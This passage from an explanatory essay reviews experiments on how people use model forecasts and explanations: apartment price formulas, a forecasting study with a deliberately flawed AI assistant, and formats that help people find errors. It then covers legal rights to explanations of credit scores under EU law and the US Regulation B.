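Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the prediction for the strange apartment as well as anyone else.

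Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they told some of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who weren't told, those who saw the formula again corrected the model's forecasts less than those who saw a black box. Participants who were told corrected more, and the difference between formula and black box was no longer significant. An exact explanation evidently doesn't guarantee that its reader will look at the right part of it, although these participants were members of the public, and a pump engineer might get more from a formula about pumps.

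### Help from a deliberately flawed assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, let people question a language model while they forecast. The 991 participants estimated six figures for the end of 2023, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. One group used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model that was under instructions not to forecast at all. The average errors, on a scale that makes the six questions comparable, were:

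| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Flawed instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Across all six questions, the difference between the good and the flawed assistant could be due to chance. The good one did better when the researchers left out a question about Bitcoin's computing power, but they decided to leave it out after seeing the data.

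The flawed assistant may have helped people forecast despite its bad reasoning, because its users could still get numbers and background from a much stronger model than the control group had. When the researchers asked both assistants directly for a forecast on the migrant question, the flawed one was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good one. People who used the flawed assistant had about the same error on this question as the control group (0.68 and 0.71), while the good assistant's users had half as much (0.34). No group received the strong model's numbers without its reasons, so the experiment can't show what the reasons added.

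### Formats that help people find errors

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources were the only addition that clearly helped people reject wrong answers, although participants clicked on them less than 30% of the time. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of this benefit, as people accepted wrong answers 76.9% of the time, up from 68.2% with sources alone. But the explanation also made people more likely to accept right answers, so if a model is right more than about 57% of the time, the combination would lead people to more correct answers than any of the other three formats.

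These sources were real and relevant, and a single page could answer a question about Brazil's population, but no page can confirm whether a central bank will cut rates next month.

Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One of Theta's explanations, for example, put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't introduced the contradictions deliberately, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

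Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer, but the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance. Larger studies should test this format, because it is easy to produce and gives readers at least one reason to doubt the answer.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Their 50 participants checked solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Some solutions contained one planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants preferred layouts that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred layouts also led to more false alarms about correct solutions. A forecasting service that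 chose its format by customer ratings could therefore end up with one that makes mistakes harder to find. Ratings in the forecasting tournament had a similar problem, because raters rewarded length.

The apartment experiments suggest that a service could ask users for their own estimate before showing the forecast, and warn them when a case is unlike those the model learned from. Neither change involves the explanation. The experiments tested only the warning directly. The third experiment differed from the others in several ways, so it can't isolate the effect of asking for an estimate first.

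### Explaining a credit score to the person it is about

A credit score forecasts whether someone will fail to repay a loan. Like the worker whom a model scored "unreliable", an applicant who is refused a loan needs to know what information about her went into the score and what would have changed the result.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. EU data protection law already entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that means. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on case C-203/22, states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge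 the decision.

datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central requirement: on request, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story about why people like her tend to default. But the company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and the Court considered that a complex formula wouldn't be intelligible enough anyway. It suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The ruling therefore asks for a true but partial account of the computation, in a form that she can use.

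MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A company also can't avoid these duties just by having someone else make the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

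Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when the decision isn't automated. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects a loan applicant in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help an applicant whose loan officer weighed other facts after looking at a score. The lender has to explain the reasons for its decision rather than the model's computation, and the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same one.

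The starting date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 is less clear. The AI Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a group that includes credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for the others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that no credit-scoring system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules begin. Applicants therefore can't safely count on the right before December 2027.

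In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must be the main factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The law therefore requires some faithfulness to the model, and lenders can use feature attributions to pick the factors. But the official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may list "length of residence" without saying how much longer the applicant would have to stay at her address.

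The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for payment history. A lender may compare her with applicants who only just passed, or with all applicants:

| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 22 |

A rejected applicant falls furthest short on payment history when compared with those who just passed (10 points, against 5 for income), but on income when compared with all applicants (20 points, against 12 for payment history). A notice giving either shortfall as the main reason would be accurate, but the first would lead her to check her payment records for errors and the second to look for a better-paid job.
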